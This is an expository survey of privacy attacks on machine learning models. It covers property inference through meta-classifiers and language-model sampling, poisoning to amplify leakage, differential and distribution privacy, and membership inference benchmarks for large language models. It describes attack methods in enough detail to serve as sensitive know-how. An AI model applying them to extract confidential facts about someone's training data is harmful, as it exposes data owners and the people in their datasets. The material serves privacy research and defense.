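In one experiment, the property was that all the speakers had an Indian accent. The speech recognizer used hidden Markov models, which store the average and variance of a set of acoustic measurements for each phoneme (a basic sound of the language). The meta-classifier labeled 922 of 1,016 phoneme descriptions correctly. When Ateniese and colleagues used only the five phonemes that differed most between accents, the meta-classifier labeled 306 of 314 correctly.

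The other experiment used support vector machines that distinguished web traffic from requests to look up internet addresses. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training records closest to that boundary. Half of the 70 shadow models trained on web traffic that went only to Google, and half on web traffic that never went to Google. The meta-classifier labeled 96% of the stored records correctly. This is less surprising than the result on accents, because an attacker who inspects a support vector machine can read part of its training data directly.

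Both scores count phonemes or stored records, not whole classifiers. An attacker could probably get a more reliable result by combining all the meta-classifier's answers for one target. But the meta-classifier only had to distinguish extremes, such as training sets with only Indian speakers from those with none. The researchers acknowledge that a commercial product would be unlikely to use models trained on such one-sided data.

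Neural networks add a difficulty, because the neurons within a layer are interchangeable. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with incoming weights (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Swapping the neurons along with their outgoing connections leaves the network's function unchanged, but its list of weights now begins with −1, 3 instead of 2, 1. A layer of 32 neurons has about 10^35 equivalent orders, and a meta-classifier that takes the raw list as input would have to learn that they all represent the same function.

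Ganju and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 by giving the meta-classifier a description of each layer that doesn't depend on the order of its neurons. As Suri and Evans explain, the meta-classifier applies one learned function to every neuron's weights and adds up the results. If the function turned (a, b) into (a², ab), for example, the two neurons above would give (4, 2) and (1, −3), and the sum would be (5, −1) in either order.

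Ganju and colleagues reported that their attack could tell, with 97% accuracy, whether an income classifier's training data was 38% or 65% women. Suri and Evans reproduced this result, but accuracy fell to 62% when they gave the model's owner and the attacker separate records and kept the size of the datasets and the share of high earners constant. The original attack's meta-classifier had apparently picked up other differences between the datasets. For instance, if women in the data are less likely than men to have high incomes, a dataset with a larger share of women also has a smaller share of high earners, which changes the model too.

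An attacker might exploit a correlation like that one if it also held for the real target. Records shared between the attacker and the target model's trainer are a more serious flaw in the experiment, because a real attacker would seldom have any. In a test on models that detect networks of hijacked computers, Suri and Evans got near-perfect accuracy when the attacker and the trainer drew on the same pool of data, and at most 63% when they didn't.

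### Measuring the leak in records

Suri and Evans turned the attack into a game modeled on the membership game of Yeom and colleagues:

1. The attacker names two versions of a public population, such as faces of which 50% or 80% are women's.
2. The owner flips a fair coin to choose one version, draws a training set from it and trains a model.
3. The attacker examines the model and guesses which version the owner used.

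The attacker's advantage is the chance of answering "80%" when that is true, minus the chance of answering "80%" when it is false.

Accuracy in this game depends heavily on the two candidates, since 50% and 51% are much harder to tell apart than 50% and 100%. Suri and Evans therefore convert it into a number of records. They ask how many records an attacker would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well. If the two shares are a and b, with a smaller than b, and the attack's accuracy is ω, their formula is:

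n = ln(4ω(1 − ω)) / ln(max(a/b, (1 − b)/(1 − a)))

For shares of 50% and 80% and an accuracy of 75%, this gives ln(0.75) / ln(0.625), or about 0.6 records. That is too low to take literally, because the formula comes from a loose upper limit on what n records could reveal. In this example, the best possible test is right only 70% of the time with three records and needs four to reach 75%. The measure is more useful for comparing attacks than as a count of records.

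The attacker may also want to estimate the share without first naming two candidate values. Here, Suri and Evans divide share × (1 − share) by the squared error of the estimate. This version has a worse problem, because a guess made without looking at any model can still score many records. If the true share is 40%, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.01 and a score of 0.24 / 0.01 = 24 records. The errors themselves are easier to interpret than this score.

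For the smile detector, Suri and Evans trained the target networks on 36,000 photographs of celebrities and gave the attacker 22,000 others. The attacker trained 800 shadow models for each share of women and fed their parameters to a version of Ganju and colleagues' meta-classifier that Suri and Evans had extended to image networks. The table shows the results for this and four other combinations of task and property. The third column gives the smallest difference between two shares at which the best attack was right at least 75% of the time. The last column gives the root mean squared error of a meta-classifier that estimated the share directly.

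| Model's task | Share the attacker wants | Difference needed | Typical error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting smiles | Women | 50 points | 17 points |
| Telling sex from a photograph | Young people | 60 points | 22 points |
| Predicting income | Women | 50 points | 23 points |
| Predicting income | White people | 60 points | 30 points |
| Judging age from X-rays of hands | Female patients | 20 points | 3 points |

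The attacker could tell a smile detector trained on equal numbers of men and women from one trained on a single sex, but could not reliably tell it from one trained on 80% women. An attacker who always answered 50% would have had a typical error of about 32 points in the first four rows, so the income model revealed almost nothing about race.

The X-ray model leaked far more. Girls' bones mature earlier than boys', so the mix of sexes probably affects how the model estimates age. Suri and Evans also trained only two layers of the network, which leaves a meta-classifier less to analyze. Models trained on a network of citations between scientific papers also leaked a lot. The attacker could estimate the average number of links per paper, which ranged from 9 to 17, with a typical error of about 0.6.

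Some attacks need much less work and only black-box access. In one, the attacker trains 50 models per candidate share, finds the test set on which the two groups of models differ most in accuracy, and sets a threshold on the target model's accuracy on that set. For the share of women in the income data, the median leakage from this attack was about the same as from the meta-classifier, which used 800 models per share.

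### Asking a language model for samples

A classifier returns only predictions, but a language model can produce new text that resembles its training data. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used this ability in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* to estimate the share of women among the patients in a medical dataset. They fine-tuned three open models on 6,500 patient-doctor conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were female.

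The simpler attack needs only black-box access. The attacker prompts the model with three openings, such as a patient's greeting to the doctor, and collects 2,000 continuations of each. Another language model labels each patient's sex, and the attacker counts the labels. In the second attack, the attacker trains 35 or more shadow models on data with known shares of women, then learns how the share affects the frequency of words such as "his" and "her" in the text these models generate.

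The table gives the average error in percentage points for Llama 3, the newest of the three models. The result depended on whether the model had trained on whole conversations or only on the doctors' answers.

| Attack | Trained on | 30% women | 50% women | 70% women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting patients | Whole conversations | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Word frequencies | Whole conversations | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
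| Counting patients | Answers only | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Word frequencies | Answers only | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

Patients usually reveal their sex in the question. A model trained only on the answers gets little training in reproducing the questions, so the patients it invents partly reflect its original training. Before fine-tuning, 63% of Llama 3's invented patients were women, which may explain why the error was largest when the true share was 30%. Asking the model directly for the percentage produced errors of 14 to 20 points when the true share was 30% or 70%.

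Diagnoses appear in both the questions and the answers, and counting worked for some of them after either kind of training. After training on whole conversations, the error was 0.6 points for mental disorders (5.1% of the data), 1.8 points for digestive disorders (12.7%) and 4.6 points for childbirth (10.6%). Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to write about childbirth. The attack also requires few samples, since 500 were enough to bring the error on patients' sex below two points.

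An owner can try to correct the model's output after fine-tuning. In a follow-up, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) had a model generate conversations and then trained it to prefer those about whichever sex was under-represented, until the two were about equally common. They tried training with pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and with rewards. For an older Llama model trained on whole conversations, the counting attack's error rose from 3.5 points to 17.4 with pairs and 13.6 with rewards, compared with about 13 for always answering 50%. The model's medical answers stayed about as good as before.

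The defense was weaker against the attack that used word frequencies. The attacker's error rose only from 3.3 points to 6.9 with pairs and 8.2 with rewards, which is still clearly better than guessing. The attacker could also recover some information by using openings that the defense hadn't trained on, especially from the model trained with rewards. The owner has to choose in advance which property to hide, and this kind of training isn't designed to hide the others.

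### Attackers who take part in training

In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their records. Each computes changes to the parameters from its own data, and a server averages the changes. If there are only two parties, either can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's. To infer whether the other party's data has some property, it can train a meta-classifier on changes computed from batches of its own data with and without that property. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (Chen and Ohrimenko, 2023) credits Melis and colleagues with a property inference attack on federated learning in 2019. Such an attacker has an advantage over someone who sees only the finished model, because each change reflects the data that one party, or a few, used in one round.

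A participant can also poison the training data by adding records designed to make the model leak more. Suppose, for example, that the smile detector's honest data consists of 10,000 photographs. A tenth of the faces have ambiguous expressions, and 60% of those are labeled "not smiling". The attacker adds 90 ambiguous photographs of women, all labeled "smiling".

| Share of women | Ambiguous women, "not smiling" | Ambiguous women, "smiling" | "Smiling" after poisoning |
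|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 120 | 210 |
| 60% | 360 | 240 | 330 |

If the model predicts the more common label for such faces, it now outputs "smiling" when 30% of the photographs show women and "not smiling" when 60% do. Without the poison, it would have output "not smiling" in both cases. The attacker can now detect, with a few queries, a difference that was hard to see before, even if the model returns only labels. Salem and colleagues cite work by Mahloujifar and colleagues and by Chaudhari and colleagues confirming that poisoning increases property leakage.

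### Why differential privacy leaves the share exposed

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of women among its 10,000 patients, after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10. This satisfies differential privacy with an ε of about 0.5 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, so nobody can tell with much confidence whether a particular woman's record was included. But an error of 10 patients changes the share of women by only 0.1 percentage points, so an attacker can still easily tell whether the share is 50% or 55%.

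Salem and colleagues use a noisy count of this kind to prove that differential privacy for records doesn't imply protection against property inference. If p is the share of women in the population, n the number of records and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the attacker's estimate of p has a variance of

p(1 − p)/n + σ²/n²

Both terms shrink as the dataset grows, so a larger dataset makes the attack easier. To hide the difference between 50% and 55%, the hospital would have to conceal a change in 500 records, and a guarantee that protects single records is far too weak for that.

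Hiding a property of the training set also doesn't protect its members. If the hospital published every patient's record but deleted a field unrelated to all the others, nobody could work out that field's average, but anyone could look up who was a patient. Salem and colleagues conclude that protection against property inference neither implies nor is implied by protection against any of the other attacks they study. They also cite experiments in which neural networks trained with DP-SGD still leaked properties.

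Distribution privacy, which Kawamoto and Murakami proposed in 2019, adapts the guarantee to facts about a population. The owner lists pairs of distributions that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as populations with 45% and 55% high earners. For every pair (θ₁, θ₂) and every set R of possible outputs, the release must satisfy

P(output is in R, if the data came from θ₁) ≤ e^ε × P(output is in R, if the data came from θ₂) + δ

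The probabilities account for both the random draw of the data and any added noise. Chen and Ohrimenko show how to achieve this by adding noise in proportion to the difference in the published statistic's expected value between the two distributions. If the average age is 38 in a population with 45% high earners and 40 in one with 55%, the noise has to mask a difference of two years. A statistic whose distribution is the same in both populations needs no noise.

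The method was tested on five statistics about groups of 100 people from census data, including average age and the number of women. Without protection, an attacker could tell groups with 45% high earners from those with 55% about 75% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the noise reduced the success rate to close to 50%.

The protection greatly reduced accuracy. Even at ε = 0.2, which requires less noise, the most accurate version of the method had a combined error of about 70 across the five statistics, when the number of women can only range from 0 to 100. The standard method for hiding a whole group with differential privacy had an error of about 7,400. Collecting more records wouldn't solve the problem, because the two-year difference in the example stays the same however many people the owner surveys. Under differential privacy, by contrast, the noise needed for an average shrinks as the dataset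 grows.

The owner also has to know how the published statistics depend on the secret, which is feasible for five averages but much harder for the parameters of a neural network. Chen and Ohrimenko didn't test their method on trained models.

### A leak or the model's purpose

Membership inference compares members with non-members, which excludes general facts. In property inference, the attacker wants a general fact, so no such comparison can separate a leak from ordinary learning. Suri and Evans acknowledge that the two are hard to distinguish. Their game doesn't distinguish them either, because the attacker may choose any two distributions. For example, smoking could cause cancer in one but not the other, and a good medical model ought to reveal which is true.

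The practical answer that Huang and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper is that the facts owners want to hide are often unrelated to the model's task. A customer service model has to answer questions, but it can do so without revealing that most of the company's customers are poor. A smile detector has to learn what smiling women and smiling men look like, but it could learn this from many different mixtures of the two.

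This test works for those examples but fails when the secret is part of the task. A model that estimates a patient's risk of HIV has to account for how common HIV is among the hospital's patients, which the hospital may want to hide. A model trained to write realistic conversations is also meant to reproduce the mix of patients it learned from. In such cases the owner can't keep the secret without making the model worse, and has to decide whether to release the model at all.

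The owner of a training set isn't always entitled to hide a fact about it, even when the task doesn't depend on that fact. Salem and colleagues point out that an auditor could use property inference to find out whether a training set under-represents some group. Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that their defense could conceal such a bias. A face recognition company might call the share of dark-skinned faces in its data a trade secret, while the people its product misidentifies have good reason to ask for that figure. A mathematical definition can't settle this dispute, but under distribution privacy the owner must at least state which facts are secret, so that others can object.

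### Who gets hurt

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk. The attacker learns something general about the dataset, such as whether it contained traffic to Google or consisted mostly of images of white men. Such information may embarrass the model's producer but can hardly reveal anything private about a specific person.

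Much of the research doesn't contradict him, because it concerns a different kind of harm. Ateniese and colleagues said they were interested in trade secrets rather than privacy. Suri and Evans describe a spam filter trained on a company's email. An attacker who discovered near the end of a financial quarter that an unusually high share of the messages were negative might guess that the company was doing badly and trade on that guess. Harm can also fall on a whole community. Chen and Ohrimenko mention Lebanon, which has held no national census since 1932 because the balance between religious groups is sensitive.

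The argument is weaker when the group is small or unusual and the attacker already knows who belongs to it. Suppose someone knows that a neighbor attends a certain clinic, and learns from the clinic's model that 60% of its patients have HIV. They can now put the neighbor's chance of having HIV at 60%, rather than at the rate for the general population, without any membership attack. The neighbor couldn't have prevented this by withholding their own record, just as Mary couldn't have prevented the finding about smoking. But smoking raises the risk of cancer in people generally, whereas the HIV rate is a fact about one clinic, which could have kept it private by not releasing the model.

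Knowing a property of the training set can also help with attacks on individual records. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) inferred how common an attribute was in an image classifier's training data, then used that estimate to balance the examples for an attribute inference attack. In one experiment, the attack's accuracy rose from 50% to 89%, though the size of the gain may be due more to the weakness of the original attack than to the value of knowing the property. Using the inferred property to adjust the results of a membership attack raised its accuracy only from 63% to 67%.

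Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for federated learning when a participant's data describes only one person or a few. If a phone helps train a shared model on its owner's health measurements, a property of that training set, such as a high average heart rate, is a fact about the owner.

Salem and colleagues describe a related attack called subject-level inference, which also works when many people's data goes into one training set. The attacker knows what kind of data a person produces but doesn't have the records that the model may have trained on. For example, someone with recordings of a colleague's voice might want to know whether a speech recognizer was trained on other recordings of that colleague. Formally this is property inference, because the attacker chooses between two populations of speakers, one that includes the colleague and one that doesn't, although the answer concerns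 a single person.

Differential privacy can help if it covers everything a person contributed. Marathe and Kanani defined a version that compares datasets differing in all of one person's data, which limits how much the trained model can reveal about whether that person took part.

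## Membership inference on language models

Membership in a training set is less clear-cut for text than for rows in a hospital's table, because people quote, paraphrase and copy text. A language model may have trained on several versions of a paragraph but not on the exact one the attacker has.

### What counts as a member

An attacker who has a paragraph from a newspaper article could ask whether that exact string was in the training data, or whether a near-copy was, such as a blog post that quoted the paragraph with two words changed. They could also ask whether the training data included the whole article, or anything its author wrote.

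Most research tests whether an exact string was in the training data, but developers don't train on articles as separate units. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers collect documents from the web, convert them to tokens and pack the tokens into training examples of a fixed size. A long article can be split across several examples, and one example can contain parts of several documents.

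Near-copies complicate membership inference. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* that a non-member can overlap heavily with the training data, and that a reworded member can keep its sensitive information without matching the original string. If someone's phone number is on ten web pages in the training data, leaving out one page hardly changes the model, so an attack on that page should fail even if the model has learned the number.

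Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that the training and held-out parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text, overlap substantially. Their benchmark, MIMIR, therefore drops held-out texts that share too many 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) with the training data. One version allows up to 80% overlap, so a 100-token text labelled a non-member could share 70 of its 88 runs with the training data. A stricter limit removes more of these texts but still misses paraphrases, since changing every thirteenth token leaves no 13-gram intact.

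The best definition of membership depends on why someone is asking. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strict membership, which requires the exact text, from soft membership, which also counts paraphrases. Soft membership suits checking whether a model has seen the questions on a test, because seeing a reworded question also helps the model. Strict membership is closer to the membership game, where the attacker asks about one particular record.

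### Four cheap scores

LiRA compares the target with many models, some trained with a given record and some without it. Training that many language models takes a great deal of compute, so most attacks on them instead use scores calculated from the probabilities the target assigns to each token.

The table gives invented probabilities for each word after the first in the sentence "Maria keeps her spare key under the blue flowerpot", with each word treated as one token. The reference model is another language model that hasn't trained on the sentence.

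| Word | Target, probability | Target, loss | Reference, probability | Reference, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| her | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| spare | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| key | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| under | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| blue | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| flowerpot | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.03 | 3.51 |

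The simplest score is the target's average loss, here 2.08. A lower loss suggests membership, but it may just mean the text is easy to predict.

The second score subtracts the reference model's average loss, which gives 2.08 − 2.46 = −0.38. This removes most of the effect of ordinary predictability. Over 90% of the difference comes from "blue" and "flowerpot", the details that would be hardest for a model to predict.

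The third score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib. Suppose the sentence compresses to 56 bytes, which gives a score of 0.037. A repetitive text of the same length might have a loss of 0.80 but compress to 20 bytes, for a score of 0.040. The repetitive text would look much more like a member than the sentence does on loss alone, but slightly less like one after the correction.

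The fourth score, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least likely tokens, on the assumption that a text outside the training data contains more low-probability words. With K at 25, it uses two of the eight words, "keeps" and "blue", and the score is 4.26.

Ke and colleagues add a correction for the model's uncertainty about each token. A low loss on "the" after "under" is weaker evidence of membership than a low loss on a less predictable word, because "the" is nearly certain there. Their score subtracts half the model's entropy, which measures this uncertainty, from the loss at each token, and counts only the first occurrence of each token in the text.

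### Old members and new non-members

To test such scores, researchers need to know which texts a model did and didn't train on, but few developers publish their training data. WikiMIA, a benchmark from 2023, assigns membership by date. Its members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members are articles from 2023 or later, which can't be in the training data of earlier models. Several attacks did well on it.

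But articles from 2023 also describe different events and people. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, by Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), tested classifiers that read only the candidate text and never query the model. According to Wang and colleagues, one that counted words identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack on the benchmark. The membership game rules out success of this kind by drawing members and non-members from the same population.

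*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, also concluded that Min-K% had been distinguishing texts by time period rather than by membership. Duan and colleagues tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, using the Pile's own training and held-out texts. The attacks mostly did little better than guessing. They attribute this to training with few passes over a huge dataset, and to the unclear boundary between members and non-members.

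Even after a random split, removing duplicates can leave the training and held-out parts with slightly different mixes of documents. Suppose the data contains two copies of a rare document. If both fall into the training part, removing duplicates leaves one, but if both fall into the held-out part, a filter that only compares held-out texts with training texts keeps both. Wang and colleagues cite Meeus and colleagues, who found that a word-counting classifier could reach an AUC of 0.86 on some MIMIR splits without using the model.

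A high blind score doesn't prove that the model leaks nothing. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) compares a blind classifier with attacks on a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family trained on the Pile. On code from GitHub, the AUC was 0.79 for the blind classifier, 0.81 using the loss and 0.85 for the best attack. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the blind classifier identified no members, compared with 37% using the loss and 60% for the best attack. I wouldn't treat this gap as a measurement of leakage, because a better blind classifier might have closed it, but AUC alone may understate how much the attacks add.

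Researchers still build benchmarks that use dates to separate members from non-members. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) wanted to test recent commercial models whose services return only text, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their benchmark takes its members from Wikipedia events of 2015 and 2016 and its non-members from March to September 2025. Because more than eight years separate the two groups, they probably differ in the same way as WikiMIA's.

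### A full-strength attack

The poor results on random splits could mean that language models reveal little about single texts, or only that the cheap scores are weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA itself to find out. (A later version of the paper is *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, which supplied the earlier example of answers that change between models.)

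Researchers trained over 4,000 models in the style of GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a fixed pool of texts. The largest pool had 100 million texts, whereas earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. Because the halves were random, an attack could not use a text's date to infer whether a model had trained on it.

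More reference models would have helped very little. Going from one to eight raised the AUC by 13.3%, and going from eight to 64 added another 7.6%, but doubling from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%.

In the main experiment, each model made one pass through its data, with 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the "Chinchilla" scaling law, which estimates how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing power.

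| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA therefore works on language models, but not very well. The researchers had expected vulnerability to stay about level as models and datasets grew together, and they don't have a firm explanation for why it rose and fell. Training settings may be part of the reason. In another experiment, the attack's AUC on a 140-million-parameter model was only 0.573 after the model's first pass through its training data, which they attribute to a different learning rate (the size of each training step).

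With the training set fixed at about 8.3 million texts, larger models consistently leaked more. When the dataset size varied instead, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model peaked at 0.753 with around a million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large datasets.

Repeating training data mattered more. The attack's AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset, and 0.744 against the same kind of model trained twice on half the data, for the same total number of tokens. Against the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. At very low false-positive rates, though, later passes sometimes reduced the share of members that the attack found.

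Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, which suggests that later training partly removes the effect of earlier texts on the model. Longer texts also tended to be easier to detect.

These figures may be slightly too high for models trained on fresh data, since Jälkö and colleagues showed that drawing every training set from one fixed pool can exaggerate leakage. They are still the best available evidence of an upper limit on the low-compute scores for models of this size.

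### Detecting a text and extracting it

Hayes and colleagues then took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be members of a 140-million-parameter model's training set. Of these, 713 were members. Random guessing would have found about 500, so the attack did better than chance, but even among its most confident answers, 29% were wrong.

They next checked whether the model would reproduce those 713 texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and calculated the probability that it would continue with the correct next 50. For the text it was most likely to reproduce, the probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

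Membership inference depends on how much training changes a text's probability, while extraction requires the final probability to be high. Suppose training on a text raises the probability of a 50-token continuation from 10^−40 to 10^−30. The average loss per token falls from 1.84 to 1.38. LiRA might detect this easily if other models' losses on that text vary little, but the model would still practically never write the continuation.

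Successful membership inference is therefore evidence of memorization, but not evidence that the model will output the text. The experiment covers one small model after a single pass, so it doesn't show that membership inference and extraction are always unrelated. Repetition can make both more likely to succeed, as Noor and colleagues showed for extraction using repeated canaries.

The opposite mistake is to treat correct output as proof of membership. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested the 13-billion-parameter version of mGPT, a family of multilingual models with public training data. They gave it the 100 tokens that came before an email address in that data, and it completed 527 addresses correctly, about 1% of those they tried. By their measure of overlap, the prompt already contained on average about 90% of the address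 when the model succeeded, compared with 50% when it failed.

When the model was given only a person's name and asked for an email address, most of its correct answers were Gmail addresses that closely followed the name, which anyone could guess without having seen them. When the prompt contained strong clues to the address, the model was about equally likely to find it whether or not it was in the training data.

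Luo and colleagues ran eight membership attacks on passages in 25 languages that contained email addresses. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.60. They report the larger of the AUC and one minus the AUC, so no result could fall below 0.50, and chance alone would put most results slightly above it. These attacks needed less computation than LiRA, so the result is better evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do than of what the model retains.

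### Two benchmarks from 2026

Wang and colleagues found a way to make a fair test without training new models. Developers shuffle their data before training, so the texts a model reads early and those it reads late come from the same population. If the developer has published the order of the data and a copy of the model from partway through training, the test needs only three steps:

1. Choose a saved copy of the model from before the end of its first pass.
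2. Use texts from before that point as members and texts from after it as non-members.
3. Train blind classifiers on the two groups to check that nothing else separates them.

The Pythia experiment used the checkpoint saved after 97,000 of 143,000 training steps, when the model had read over 95% of the data once. Four kinds of blind classifier had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the split is fair. Six published attacks, including loss, zlib and Min-K%, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5.

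Each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, giving a margin of error of about 0.025. The benchmark therefore rules out a useful attack on typical Pile texts, but not one that does very slightly better than chance. Wang and colleagues also note that attacks may still work on particular kinds of text, such as code. They didn't test LiRA because it required too much computation.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMO-DETECT*, built their benchmark around OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer published all the training data. It covers models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and three stages of training: pre-training on a very large collection of text, mid-training on smaller and more selective data, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions. It controls for four differences between members and non-members:

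- Quality. Where the developer had kept only texts above a quality score, members come from just above the cutoff and non-members from just below it.
- Date. The two groups have matching average dates and spreads, where dates are available.
- Wording. A search procedure picks members whose word frequencies match those of the non-members.
- Overlap. At most 20% of a non-member's 13-grams may appear in the training data. The actual average is 5.3%.

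A blind word-counting classifier scored within 0.02 of 0.5 on every kind of text. The 15 attacks that need no labeled examples had an average AUC of 0.58. The best of them was zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, which averaged 0.68. An attack trained on labeled members and non-members also reached 0.68, but dropped to 0.61 when its training examples came from other kinds of text.

AUCs differ greatly between kinds of data, which the overall averages don't show. The table gives AUCs averaged over the more successful attacks and the four model sizes, along with how often each member occurred in the training data.

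| Text | AUC | Copies in training data |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions with written-out reasoning | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| GSM8K (school math problems) | 0.88 | 6 |
| MATH solutions with written-out reasoning | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| General web pages | 0.62 | 9 |
| Questions and answers about math from a forum | 0.61 | 6 |
| Math from web pages | 0.57 | 1 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Problems written or collected specifically for math datasets are far more exposed than other text about math. The number of copies doesn't explain this, since the web pages occurred most often. But the counts don't include reworded versions of the same problems, which could have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues leave the cause open. On OLMo 3, a later model family, the best attacks had AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 on GSM8K.

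The ReCaLL attack puts known non-members in front of the text being tested, on the assumption that this will disturb the model's predictions more for members than for non-members. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The problems all have the same rigid format, so the added text served as an example and made the members easier to predict.

Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark with randomly chosen members, which no longer matched the non-members. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. On math web pages, for example, the mismatch raised the AUC of the loss attack by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib attack by 0.31. Results from a badly matched benchmark can therefore miss real leakage or suggest leakage that isn't there.

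The overlap filter applies only to non-members, so it removes texts full of widely copied passages from that group but leaves them among the members. Matching word frequencies wouldn't correct this, and a word-counting classifier wouldn't detect it. If widely copied passages are easier to predict, some of the modest AUCs on web pages and code may come from the filter. That would also help explain why similar attacks failed on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which draws both groups at random. The filter is unlikely to explain an AUC of 0.9 on math problems.

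### New attacks under these controls

New attacks often get their best results on the weakest tests. The attack by Ke and colleagues beat earlier scores on WikiMIA, where its average AUC was 0.696, and on a benchmark of forum posts, but both benchmarks rely on dates. Their controlled experiment provides better evidence. They continued training a model on some texts and held out others, and after a moderate amount of extra training, their score separated the two groups better than the loss did.

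Yin and colleagues developed an attack that requires the model's parameters. They split each candidate text into a beginning and an ending, and had the target model write many endings for the beginning. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding endings that resembled the real one or those of other candidates. This is meant to bring out traces of the original training that the model's ordinary outputs don't show, so that members become easier to reconstruct than non-members.

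Their results depend heavily on how they chose the non-members:

| Test | How members and non-members differ | New attack, AUC | Best older score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Non-members are newer | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Competition math (AIME) | Non-members are newer | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Olympiad math | Random split | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Olympiad math, paraphrased | Random split | 0.69 | 0.60 |

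On the random split, the new attack was no better than subtracting a reference model's loss, but it did better when the attacker had only a paraphrase, so it may be most useful for detecting soft membership.

They also report an AUC of 0.98 for a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The non-members in this test were Gemini's answers to the same questions. A model trained only on DeepSeek's writing will probably imitate its style, so an attack could succeed by recognizing which model wrote a text, without detecting any individual member.

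### Why fine-tuning exposes more

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support emails. Membership inference attacks work much better on fine-tuning data than on pretraining data, even in fair tests.

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, compared members with held-out texts from the same source on eleven datasets. Their attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, while the best earlier attack found 5.2%.

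Several of the conditions that Hayes and colleagues linked to higher leakage occur together in fine-tuning. The dataset is small (10,000 texts in one of the window-based experiments), and the model processes it several times at the very end of training. The attacker may also have an excellent reference model, because many companies start from a public model that was not trained on their data. Comparing the two models' predictions on a text removes most of the effect of how easy or hard the text is to predict.

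The comparison still reflects more than membership, because fine-tuning on medical records makes a model better at predicting medical terms in every record, including those it was not trained on. In one experiment, the average loss per token fell by 0.393 for members and 0.331 for non-members, so most of the improvement was unrelated to membership. The largest improvements were on terms typical of the subject and were about equally common in both groups.

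A few such terms can swamp an average. The window-based attack therefore slides a short window along the text and counts how often the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the original. Suppose each of two texts has ten windows:

| Text | Change in loss per window | Average improvement | Windows with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member | One falls by 9, nine rise by 0.2 | 0.72 | 1 of 10 |
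| Member | Eight fall by 0.2, two rise by 0.1 | 0.14 | 8 of 10 |

A single technical term makes the non-member look more like a member when scored by the average, but the count ranks the two correctly. In practice the attack combines windows of several sizes. Windows of three to ten tokens tend to work best, because shorter ones are noisy and longer ones are more likely to contain a term that dominates the sum.

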